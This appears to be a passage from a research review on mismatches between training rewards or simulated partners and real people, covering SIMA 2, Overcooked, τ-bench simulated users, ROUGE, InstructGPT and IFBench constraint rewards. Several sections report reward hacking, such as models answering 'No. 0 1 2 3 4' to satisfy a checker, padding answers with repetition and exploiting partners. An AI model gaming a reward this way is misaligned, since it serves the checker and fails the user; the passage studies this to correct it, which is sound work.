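SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, Google's family of language models that also take in images and video. It first learned from recordings of people playing games, including pairs of setters and solvers, mixed with Gemini's ordinary training data. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a starting point in a game, an instruction in words and a function that checks success. Most of the tasks came from contractors, who explored a random point in a game and suggested several things a player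 could do from there. The team added more by running its checking functions over recordings of human play to find moments when somebody had reached a goal.

In this stage, people suggested the tasks and programs gave the rewards. A suggestion needed a checking function to become a training task, so "perform an activity of your choice" would have been excluded. But people could suggest things that no programmer had thought of, which a fixed set of templates doesn't allow.

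The team used programs to score some of SIMA 2's tasks from the state of the game or text on the screen. For tasks that were hard to score with a program, five people watched each video and judged whether the agent had succeeded. On both sets of tasks, SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. We would expect a much worse result on the human-judged tasks if programmed rewards always taught an agent to satisfy programs at people's expense. But the two sets contain different tasks, so they don't measure how often a program and a person agree about the same attempt. The instructions also came from a prepared test suite, not from people making requests as they played.

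The team had also made its programs stricter than SIMA 1's. Where possible, an on-screen message had to stay visible for several seconds, and some tasks limited how much the agent could do after finishing. These rules make an agent less likely to succeed by passing through the right state by accident, as when it carries a ball past a bed in the Position probe.

SIMA 2 can also follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, or in emojis, such as an axe and a tree for "chop down a tree". When a user asked it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it went to the red one. This ability probably comes from the language model rather than the reward, because all the game training was in English. SIMA 1 learned language from scratch and was limited to the vocabulary in its training recordings. The SIMA 2 examples were selected, so they don't show how often it succeeds with unusual wording.

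Understanding the words is also not sufficient. Gemini models without the game training succeeded on only 3.2% or 7.0% of the program-scored tasks, depending on their size. And new tasks in a new world remained hard. The team tried SIMA 2 on 50 kinds of task in Minecraft, a game it had never trained on, and it completed at least some tasks in 26 of them. SIMA 1 had managed two. (People who had never played Minecraft succeeded about 19% of the time on a subset of 16 tasks, so the test was hard for them too.)

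To improve the agent in another unfamiliar game, ASKA, the team replaced programmed rewards with scores from a Gemini model. The model watched videos of the agent and scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and another Gemini model could suggest tasks. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions so that the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of recordings. On a fixed set of tasks, SIMA 2 improved until its average score on every task passed 50. The same model supplied the training scores and measured the improvement, so human ratings would be better evidence. Still, the switch suggests that programmed rewards are limited. The team wanted a reward for any possible task, but in commercial games its programs could only detect outcomes that showed up in on-screen text, pixel colours or the agent's own actions.

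### Robots and paraphrases

Recent robotics tests suggest that agents inherit an understanding of language imperfectly. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) studied vision-language-action models, which start from a model trained on images and text and learn to control a robot. One of them, $\pi_{0.5}$, turned on a stove in a simulated kitchen 100% of the time when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but 2% of the time when it was "switch on the hot plate". Even for a version of an earlier model, $\pi_0$, that had trained on rephrased instructions, a small edit could change the success rate by up to 61 percentage points.

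When an agent depends on particular phrases, a scripted reward is probably not responsible. *SIMA 2* notes that current models of this kind learn from recorded demonstrations, without any reward. An agent can develop this dependence simply because its demonstrations used those phrases. Replacing a scripted reward with human judgements wouldn't help if the instructions in training stayed the same.

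Watts and Cui also found that a robot model can seem unable to do a task when the problem is the wording. Their models did 21 percentage points worse on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. When Watts and Cui searched for the phrasing that worked best for each task, the difference almost disappeared, so the models could often do the new tasks if given the right instruction. The researchers chose these phrasings after seeing the results, so an ordinary user wouldn't do as well. An agent might likewise have the skills for some of the 106 Playhouse requests that match no probe, but fail them because of their wording.

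Their remedy is to have a language model write 10 to 20 rules for rephrasing, based on which phrasings worked on a few training tasks, and then rewrite each new instruction once before the robot receives it. This requires no new reward and no retraining of the robot. It raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks the model had trained on. Rephrasing can't give the robot a skill it doesn't have or determine what an ambiguous request means.

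Other robot tests suggest that researchers shouldn't treat robustness to wording as one quantity. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compares published robot models on paraphrased instructions they hadn't trained on. One model, Cosmos Policy, came second in a test of robustness to other changes, such as a moved camera, but fifth on paraphrases. The benchmark's two ways of varying the language also gave different results, so a model that handles one set of paraphrases may fail on another. The 180 words in the putting task are also a limited sample of how people talk.

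Learned rewards can have the same weakness. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested general vision-language models as judges of robot behaviour. They used 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 checked paraphrases of the goals. Paraphrasing the goal could by itself change a judge's verdict on the same recording from failure to success. Reward models trained specifically on robot recordings labelled with each attempt's progress were much more stable.

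If a judge's score depends on whether someone wrote "stove" or "hot plate", an agent trained on both requests will receive different rewards for the same behaviour.

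## Human partners and simulated partners

An agent that understands a request and is scored correctly by a program can still fail with a person who behaves differently from the partner it trained with. The Playhouse experiment can't isolate the effect of this mismatch, because the instructions, the rewards and the partners all changed together. Cooperative games can isolate it better, because researchers can replace a simulated partner with a person without changing the task or the scoring. For example, if two players share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they serve, counting soups is a fair way to score them with either kind of partner.

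### How two agents settle on a convention

Researchers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Agents trained this way have beaten expert players at Go and StarCraft, despite rarely or never meeting a person in training. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why the same method may not work for cooperation in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. When one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent can only benefit from a human opponent's mistake. In their example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. An agent that plans for a perfect teammate aims for the best joint result, worth 8 points, but gets 1 when the human teammate chooses differently.

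The teammate doesn't have to make a mistake for this to happen. As an invented example, suppose two cooks carry food around a ring-shaped corridor that is too narrow for them to pass each other. They earn 1 if both go the same way round and 0 if they meet head-on. A self-play agent goes clockwise with probability $q$, and so does its copy, so the average reward and its slope are

$$J(q) = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dq} = 4q - 2$$

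At $q = 0.5$ the slope is zero, but training pushes $q$ to 1 if it drifts above 0.5 and to 0 if it drifts below. Both outcomes earn the maximum reward. The agent has learned a convention, a choice that works only because its partner makes the matching one. Paired with a person who goes clockwise 40% of the time, an agent that always goes clockwise earns 0.4, even though the scoring rule is correct and the agent's training score was perfect.

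An agent could watch which way its partner is heading and follow. But an agent trained only with copies of itself gains nothing by watching, because the copies always go the same way.

A person might also choose to go clockwise, or quickly learn to, but other conventions are harder to guess. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that trained together on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The agents used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

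### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens and designed most of them so that the cooks would get in each other's way or have to divide the work.

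The researchers trained three kinds of agent for each kitchen. One learned by self-play, another practised within a population of three agents, and the third practised with a simulated person, made by behavioural cloning from recordings of people playing together. There were about 16 recordings per kitchen. The researchers used half to train this practice partner and the other half to train a separate "proxy human" for testing. All three kinds of agent earned a scripted reward for the same task, so they differed mainly in their practice partners.

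The self-play and population agents did extremely well when paired with agents like themselves. When paired with the proxy human, they struggled to match even the cloned model of a person, which had learned only by imitation. The agent trained with the simulated person did much better.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a simulated person scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Its advantage across all kitchens was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against the self-play agent and p < 0.01 against the population agent). So partner mismatch can lower a team's score even when a program measures exactly what the players are trying to do.

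Some of the failures resembled the corridor example. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play and population agents usually expected traffic to move in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and stood waiting for soup from it while its human partner was filling the bottom one.

People also compensated for part of the mismatch. In the smallest kitchen, the self-play agent kept to one route for delivering soup even when someone was standing in it, so people learned to keep out of the way. The proxy human couldn't learn during a game, which may explain why the agents differed less with real people than in simulation.

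The result depends somewhat on which games are included. The researchers removed 41 games, many of them because the player made no attempt to cooperate and mainly watched the agent or stood in its way. They suspected that these players, who knew they were playing with an AI, wanted to see where it would fail. With the uncooperative games put back, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), while the advantage over the population agent remained. Removing these games was reasonable in a study of cooperation, but people do test and obstruct machines, and an agent meant for the public has to cope with that too.

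The simulated person also had to be accurate. Carroll and colleagues built a planning program that chose its moves using a model of its partner. It did well with an exact model of the proxy human, but with the slightly different model intended for training, it often got stuck in loops until the game ended. Agents that trained with a competent simulated partner from the start tended to exploit it by letting it do all the cooking, so in most kitchens the researchers began with self-play and phased in the simulated person later.

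### Varied partners without human data

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. A cloned partner acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it sees a wider range of situations. This variety may have helped the agent, rather than the partner's resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely because the population agents should also have benefited from variety, but three agents learning the same game together may not vary much. They suggested training one agent across many kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating.

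Later Overcooked studies better tested whether variety in training helps. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to work with a set of deliberately different conventions and tested it with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. This agent was the only one of four to beat the average score people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The self-play convention best described what people did in about half of the situations where conventions differed, so an agent that knew only that convention would have been wrong about its partner in the other half.

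In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchen layouts as well as the partners. They trained a population of self-play agents, each across many computer-generated kitchens, and kept copies from early, middle and late in training so that the population included both clumsy and skilled cooks. They then froze these agents and trained a new one to work with all of them. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, and to do this well it had to anticipate its partner's actions.

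In a smaller game with two goals, two agents earned a reward only if both stood on the same goal. An agent trained by self-play on many layouts coped with new goal positions but scored lower with a new partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, it earned about half as much as an agent that had also practised with varied partners. Training on many layouts therefore doesn't necessarily prevent agents from forming conventions that new partners don't share, although Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work found such training helpful with human partners in Overcooked.

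The researchers then had 73 people play in two Overcooked kitchens with six kinds of agent. Their agent earned the highest average score, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. It had never practised in those two kitchens, while four of the other five agents had trained in them. It learned without recordings of people or human judgements, and its reward was still the game's score.

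This supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had doubted. If half of an agent's practice partners go clockwise round the corridor and half go anticlockwise, always going the same way earns the agent only 0.5 on average. It can earn more by watching its partner and following, which also works with people.

Variety among simulated partners doesn't help if it leaves out something that people care about. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and cooks tomato soup, though this takes extra moves. Agents trained on the score all learn to make onion soup, so a population of them varies only in how it makes that soup. An agent trained with that population spoiled the player's tomato soup. This failure combines partner mismatch with criterion mismatch, because the score counts soups, while the player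 also cared about the kind of soup.

### Conventions in language

Agents can form many more private conventions with words than with movements. In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that answers questions about a picture its partner can't see. The agent first learned by imitating human dialogues. In earlier work, researchers had then let it practise with a second agent that asked the questions, and had used reinforcement learning to reward the pair for helping the questioner identify the picture. After this practice, the pair found the right picture significantly more often.

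Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced the artificial questioner with people. A person read a one-sentence caption, asked an agent nine questions and then clicked on pictures from a pool until they found the right one. The wrong pictures resembled the right one, so that the answers would matter. They collected 560 games, half with the agent that had only imitated people and half with the one that had also practised with the artificial questioner. They paid players a fixed sum for each set of ten games, plus bonuses for good guesses to encourage them to try their best.

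The two agents did not differ significantly in the number of guesses, which is a fair measure of success in this game. The improvement seen when two machines played together did not appear with people. This may be because the artificial questioner had learned a private convention, drawing information from small differences in the answerer's wording that a person would ignore. The experiment doesn't test that explanation. A non-significant result also can't rule out a small benefit, and the agent didn't become clearly worse with people.

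In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), agents bargained in English over how to divide a few objects, such as books, hats and balls, and a program scored each agent by the value of what it got. The agents first learned from human negotiations. When both continued to learn from the score while talking to each other, their language drifted away from ordinary English. The score did not depend on using English, so any wording that both agents responded to could earn the same points.

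The researchers kept the two agents from drifting into a code of their own by updating only one and keeping the other fixed as an imitation of human negotiators, so it could not learn a new code. The updated agent can still find wording that exploits the fixed partner's mistakes, so this method doesn't guarantee that it will do well with people.

Another remedy is to penalise the agent for departing from human behaviour. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need each other's support, and in the "no-press" version they can't exchange messages. In simplified form, their agent's policy $\pi$ maximises

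$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{score}] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{human}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{human}}$ is a policy learned by imitating people, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's choices depart from it, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary self-play, and if $\lambda$ is very large, the agent imitates people. With a value in between, the agent can still look for better moves, but it loses points for moves people would rarely make, and it expects other players to behave roughly like people.

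In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of the agent averaged higher scores than every person who played more than two games. The game's rules provided the reward, and nobody trained a model of human judgements. Diplomacy is also competitive, so some of this success came from strength of play and isn't evidence of better cooperation. The cloning loss that the Playhouse agents kept during reinforcement learning was a similar safeguard.

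### Setters that imitate people

DeepMind also tried simulated partners in the Playhouse. Its main method, setter-replay, plays back recorded setters, who can't react to the solver. In an appendix to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the team replaced the recordings with agents trained by behavioural cloning to imitate setters. The team kept these setters' weights fixed while the solvers practised with them, so the two couldn't develop a code together. A learned setter can respond to what the solver does, but the team points out that it also has to produce requests that make sense, are possible in that house and vary enough to be useful practice.

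In live trials, solvers trained with learned setters did as well as those trained with setter-replay, but they did significantly worse on the 162 challenging scenarios. The difference disappeared on the team's older, easier scenarios.

The solver probably scored lower on the hard scenarios because the learned setters seldom came up with the unusual requests that people invent to catch an agent out. A network that imitates typical setters will mostly produce typical requests, while replaying the recordings at least preserves the rare ones. The choice of partner would then have lowered the score by limiting instruction coverage. Partner mismatch probably isn't the cause, because the setter in those tests doesn't react to the agent, so the score can't reflect how the solver deals with a partner's reactions.

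The live result is harder to interpret because practice with a partner who reacts gave no visible advantage. Reactions may matter little when most requests take one turn, or the learned setters may not have reacted much like people. DeepMind published these scores only as charts and described the experiment as an initial exploration.

### People and simulated customers

Today, language models often play the human partner. They are used to test agents that serve customers, write software or interview patients, because a company can run thousands of simulated conversations overnight. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked how well these simulated users stand in for people. ("Sim2Real" is a term from robotics for the difference between a simulator and the real world.)

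Zhou and colleagues used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from the customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent can look up and change records in a database and has to follow company policy. A program gives a reward of 1 if the database ends up in the expected state and 0 if it doesn't. Normally a language model plays the customer from written instructions. Zhou and colleagues gave the same instructions to 451 people, who held 495 conversations, three for each of the 165 tasks. They then ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

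The program scored the agent as successful in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%. The agent, tasks and scoring program were the same, so the increase came from the customers. The highest of 31 results will include some luck, so 14 points is probably a slight overestimate for that simulator. The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or characters than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, since the models didn't resemble people by other measures either.

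The simulators made the agent's work easier. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49% of turns, compared with 15% for people. In a task about returning an air purifier, the person typed a name and postcode with no explanation, gave other details only when asked, and needed eight turns. The simulated customer wrote full sentences, volunteered the details and finished in three turns. When an agent brought up the wrong booking, a person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while the simulated customer apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

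*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in requests for help with planning. It compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. People mostly worked through a task step by step, while the simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when they were choosing gifts. This comparison is less tightly controlled, because the people talked to a wider range of assistants and had 79 tasks, while the simulated users had 22.

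To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four describe how the customer talks, one compares the agent's success rates, and one compares the customer's ratings of the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably more humanlike. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

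Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of turns, about twice as often as people, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The test used a single prompt on a small set of tasks, and a better prompt might work.

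### Ratings and rewards on τ-bench

Simulated users also rated the agent too generously. After each conversation, people filled in a survey about the result and the quality of the service, and language models answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for how human-like it was and by 18% for the overall score, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. A team that relied on these ratings would overestimate how pleasant its agent is to deal with.

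The τ-bench program's rewards also differed from people's judgments. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. If both figures define success in the same way, people judged conversations successful about as often whether the reward was 0 or 1. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were also almost the same for both groups.

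The reward was only weakly associated with people's verdicts on task success, at 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward is "orthogonal" to the quality people perceive, which is a little too strong for task success. Some of this association comes from requests that company policy didn't allow. When people said that the agent had refused for this reason and explained why, the program gave a reward of 1 in 81% of cases.

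Customers can misjudge whether a task succeeded, because they can't see the database and may not know the company's rules. Someone who gets a refund against company policy will probably report a success, while the program correctly records a failure. The program is probably wrong in other cases. Other researchers have found errors in the tasks and rewards of this version of τ-bench, and requiring an exact match with one expected database state rules out other acceptable solutions.

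These disagreements make the difference in success rates harder to interpret. A person playing a customer may misread the instructions or accept a different flight from the one in the script. The program can then reject the final database even though the customer is satisfied. Simulators may follow the script more closely, so some of the 14 points could reflect how the program scores people's deviations rather than how well the agent served them. The study shows that replacing simulators with people lowers the measured success rate, but not how much of the drop is due to partner mismatch and how much to criterion mismatch.

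The human figures have other limits. All the participants lived in the United States, 89% reported English as their main language, and they were acting out requests they didn't have. A customer who has lost real money may be less patient. The researchers also used a language model to remove conversations in which people had played their role badly. In a check on 51 conversations, it wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. Some of the people it removed may have been the least like a simulator, as with the uncooperative players in the Overcooked study. If so, the real difference between people and simulators would be larger.

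### When practice with a simulator helps people

Zhou and colleagues only tested a finished agent, but researchers also use simulated users to train agents. *UserRL* (Qian and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains language models through reinforcement learning in practice environments where another language model plays the user. An inflated test score doesn't prove that such training is useless, because an agent can still learn from an overly polite simulator to look up the right order before changing it.

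The training signal depends on how often the simulator creates each kind of difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time when customers give all the details at the start and 30% of the time when it has to draw them out. If 90% of simulated customers and 40% of real ones give all the details at the start, the agent succeeds 75% of the time in simulation and 50% of the time with people. Raising the 30% success rate to 40% would increase the agent's average reward by only 1 point in simulation, compared with 6 points with real customers. Training might therefore neglect the skill that people need most, even if the reward program never makes a mistake.

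In the games, practice with simulated partners carried over to people when researchers modelled the partners on recordings of people, as in Overcooked and Diplomacy, or when the partners differed enough that the agent had to adapt to each of them. In Overcooked, as few as eight recordings per kitchen were enough. Practice carried over less well when two agents learned together and nothing kept their behaviour close to that of humans, because they could raise their score by adapting to each other's habits.

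A language model that plays a customer partly meets the first condition, because it learned from text that people wrote and usually stays fixed while the agent trains. It won't invent a private code with the agent as the negotiators did. But simulated customers vary less than real ones. Using several different models as customers might help, but not if all of them are patient and forthcoming, because the agent would then get no practice with customers who are impatient or withhold information.

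The Overcooked results also suggest that variety will be harder to achieve in conversation. A kitchen allows a limited number of sensible routes and ways to share the work, so a population of self-play agents can cover many of them without human data. Self-play can't produce the ways customers phrase a complaint or forget an order number. A simulator has to learn these from people, and researchers have to check it against people it hasn't learned from. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the agents still rank the same.

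## Language models rewarded by programs

DeepMind's scripted-reward agent never practised on requests that people had typed, because most of those requests had no success test. Scripted and learned rewards are easier to compare in language models, because a program can compute some score for almost any answer, based on, for example, how many words it shares with a stored answer or whether it contains exactly five numbers. Researchers can therefore train one model on a program's score and another on a learned reward, give both the same requests, and compare the answers. If each exchange ends after one answer, the model also has no partner whose behaviour could differ between training and use.

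### Summaries scored by word overlap

Researchers often score automatic summaries with ROUGE, a program that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. If the reference were "The bridge will close in May for repairs", the false summary "The bridge will not close in May for repairs" would contain all eight of its words. The accurate summary "Repairs will shut the crossing this spring" would contain only three.

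Earlier work had found that ROUGE ranks summarisation systems much as people do. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) examined 2,500 individual summaries and found that ROUGE was poor at identifying the ones people liked. Both findings can be true because ROUGE's errors partly cancel out when a system's scores are averaged. Reinforcement learning, however, rewards summaries individually. When the researchers instead trained summarisers on a reward learned from human ratings, people rated the results significantly higher than those of the best existing systems.

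In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared the two criteria using larger models. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them with the Bradley-Terry loss, and used it to train a summariser. People preferred summaries optimised for the learned reward to those optimised for ROUGE. The task was the same in both cases, so the preference reflects criterion mismatch and not a difference in the range of instructions.

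The learned reward had an advantage because it came from labellers whom the researchers had trained to share their idea of a good summary, and labellers also judged the results. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The trained models also wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their win rate against summaries written by people by about five percentage points, though the larger model still won about 65% of the comparisons.

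ROUGE is also an easy program to beat because it measures word overlap, which nobody wants for its own sake. The experiment shows that a poor criterion can do damage even when the requests stay the same. A better program might do much less damage, such as one that checks whether code passes its tests, which programmers do want.

### InstructGPT and public task collections

Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from a single task to the varied requests that OpenAI's customers typed. They started from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Contractors wrote answers for it to imitate and then ranked its own answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. They called the result InstructGPT.

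For comparison, the researchers also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions. Contractors then judged all the models on prompts from customers whose data had been kept out of training. They compared each model with a baseline trained on the contractors' written answers but without the reward model.

| What GPT-3 learned from | How often people preferred it to the baseline |
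|---|---|
| Public tasks (T0) | 26.8% |
| Public tasks (FLAN) | 29.8% |
| Contractors' answers to prompts (the baseline) | 50% by definition |
| Contractors' answers, then the learned reward (InstructGPT) | 73.4% |

The paper calls the models trained on public tasks "slightly worse" than the baseline, which seems too mild, since two equally good models would each win about half the time.

These results resemble the Playhouse results, but they don't compare two rewards, because the FLAN and T0 models learned by imitating stored answers, not from a program's reward. They also trained on different requests. The baseline helps to separate the effect of the requests from that of the training method, because it also learned by imitation, but mostly from the kinds of prompt that customers send. It easily beat both public-task models, so the training data mattered a great deal even before the learned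 reward was added. Adding the reward raised the win rate from 50% to 73.4%, but this isn't a clean test of the reward either, because this step used 31,000 prompts, more than twice as many as the written answers covered.

Public tasks prepared models poorly for customers' prompts. In about 57% of those prompts, customers asked the model to write something or to brainstorm. In only about 6% did they ask it to classify something or to answer a question from supplied text, which a program can often grade against a stored answer. A typical prompt was "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". A program could check that the response contains five ideas, but not whether any of them would help.

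Training on human feedback lowered scores on several public tests, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing in further training on ordinary text, without making the answers less popular with labellers.

### Rewarding the constraint without the answer

Many requests have a part that a program can check and a part that it can't. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the reward covers only the part a program can check. They used IFBench, a test by Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) that adds one or more constraints on the form of the answer to each request and uses programs to check whether the answer meets them.

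One constraint was to include exactly five numbers. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received only the underlying request, it wrote a proper explanation, which three language models acting as judges scored 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the constraint was added, its entire answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The program checking the constraint gave this answer full credit, but the judges' average score was 2.00.

All the leading models in this comparison wrote good answers without constraints. With constraints, the models that satisfied more of them tended to write worse answers. This matters for anyone choosing a model, because Artificial Analysis, a widely used ranking service, bases its instruction-following score only on the IFBench programs. But these models come from different companies and differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this pattern what caused the worse answers.

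Three pairs of models from the OLMo 3 family provide a closer comparison. In each pair, one version had finished training on preferences between answers, and the other had continued with RLVR, in which programs check the answers. The RLVR version satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers in all three pairs. Its additional training also included other tasks, so the constraints may not be the only cause.

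Yoon and colleagues therefore did the training themselves. They used 95,373 prompts, each an ordinary request with one to five checkable constraints, and five model settings. These were Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each with and without a stage of written reasoning before the answer, and Tülu 3 with 8 billion weights. If a prompt has $n$ constraints and the answer meets $k$ of them, the reward is

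$$r_{\text{ver}} = \frac{k}{n}$$

This formula doesn't include the request itself. After training, average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100. But average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale from 1 to 10, with declines in all five settings.

This is close to an experiment that was not run in the Playhouse, which would give an agent varied requests and a scripted reward. The requests came from a broad collection, so a narrow range of instructions probably did not cause the decline. There was also no partner to adapt to. The programs checked what they were supposed to check, but this was only part of what a user wants. If a user asks for an explanation with five numbers, for example, a program might count the numbers without checking the explanation.

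Training on some constraints improved the models' performance on others. The training constraints came from two collections, IFEval and IFTrain, and the test constraints came from IFBench, so an 18-point gain is hard to attribute to memorisation. But the models had learned to satisfy constraints in general without learning to give a good answer at the same time.

### The term that the reward leaves out

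Bayes' rule gives one account of what is missing. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ an answer. The probability that an answer occurs and satisfies the constraints, given the request, can be written in two ways:

$$p(y,c \mid x) = p(y \mid x,c)\,p(c \mid x) = p(c \mid y,x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Dividing by $p(c \mid x)$ and taking logarithms gives the log-probability of an answer once the constraints apply:

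$$\log p(y \mid x,c) = \log p(c \mid y,x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so it can't change which answer is best. The first term depends on whether the answer meets the constraints, and the reward $r_{\text{ver}}$ stands in for it. The second depends on how natural the answer would be as a response to the request without the constraints. The reward omits this term, so a page of physics with five numbers in it scores the same as "No. 0 1 2 3 4".

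The derivation gives the probability of an answer, which may differ from its quality. The logarithm in the second term is a sum over the answer's tokens, or word pieces, so long answers have low totals. A ten-token answer that averages −5 per token totals −50, while a 485-token answer that averages −1.5 totals about −730. Taken literally, the formula would score the short answer higher. Yoon and colleagues avoid this by using the average per token, which is sensible but does not follow from Bayes' rule.

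A model can also raise its average log-likelihood without writing better answers. When given a bonus that grew with this average, the smallest model learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68 and its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, but their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 that followed training on constraints alone.

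### A bonus for ordinary-looking answers

Yoon and colleagues propose a correction called Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), which gives a bonus to answers whose likelihood falls within a normal range for the request. Before training, the model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. A frozen copy of the model then computes the average log-likelihood of each answer given only the request, without the constraints. The constrained answer sets the lower limit, $\ell_0$, and the unconstrained answer sets the upper limit, $\ell_1$.

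During training, the frozen copy computes the same quantity, $\ell$, for each new answer. When $\ell_0$ is no higher than $\ell_1$, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r_{\text{ver}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{ver}}>0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The bonus $\alpha$ is 0.1 and applies only if the answer meets at least one constraint. Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.9, and three answers satisfy every constraint. An evasive one-line answer at −5 gets a reward of 1, a normal answer at −1.2 gets 1.1, and a repetitive answer at −0.5 gets 0.

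A difference of 0.1 can be enough because the training method, GRPO, compares eight answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight meet the constraints, the original reward gives them the same score, so the model has no basis for preferring any of them. With the bonus, it can still learn to prefer the normal answers. The constraints still determine most of the reward. If a prompt has two constraints, an evasive answer that meets both scores 1, and a normal answer that meets only one scores 0.6.

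These are the averages over the five settings:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Constraint reward alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved answer quality but kept less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction. Some of the lost gain was probably worth little, since it consisted of answers like DeepSeek's. When the constraint reward turned a failed constraint into a satisfied one, answer quality fell by an average of 2.05 points, compared with 0.28 under CALIF.

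Both limits are necessary. The smallest model's quality fell to 2.16 without the lower limit, which keeps evasive answers from earning the bonus, and to 3.51 without the upper one.

Ordinary RLVR already penalizes a model for moving away from the original, so a simpler remedy is to increase that penalty. However, a larger penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. For the smallest model, a penalty fifty times larger restored quality to its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00.

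### Judges and examples

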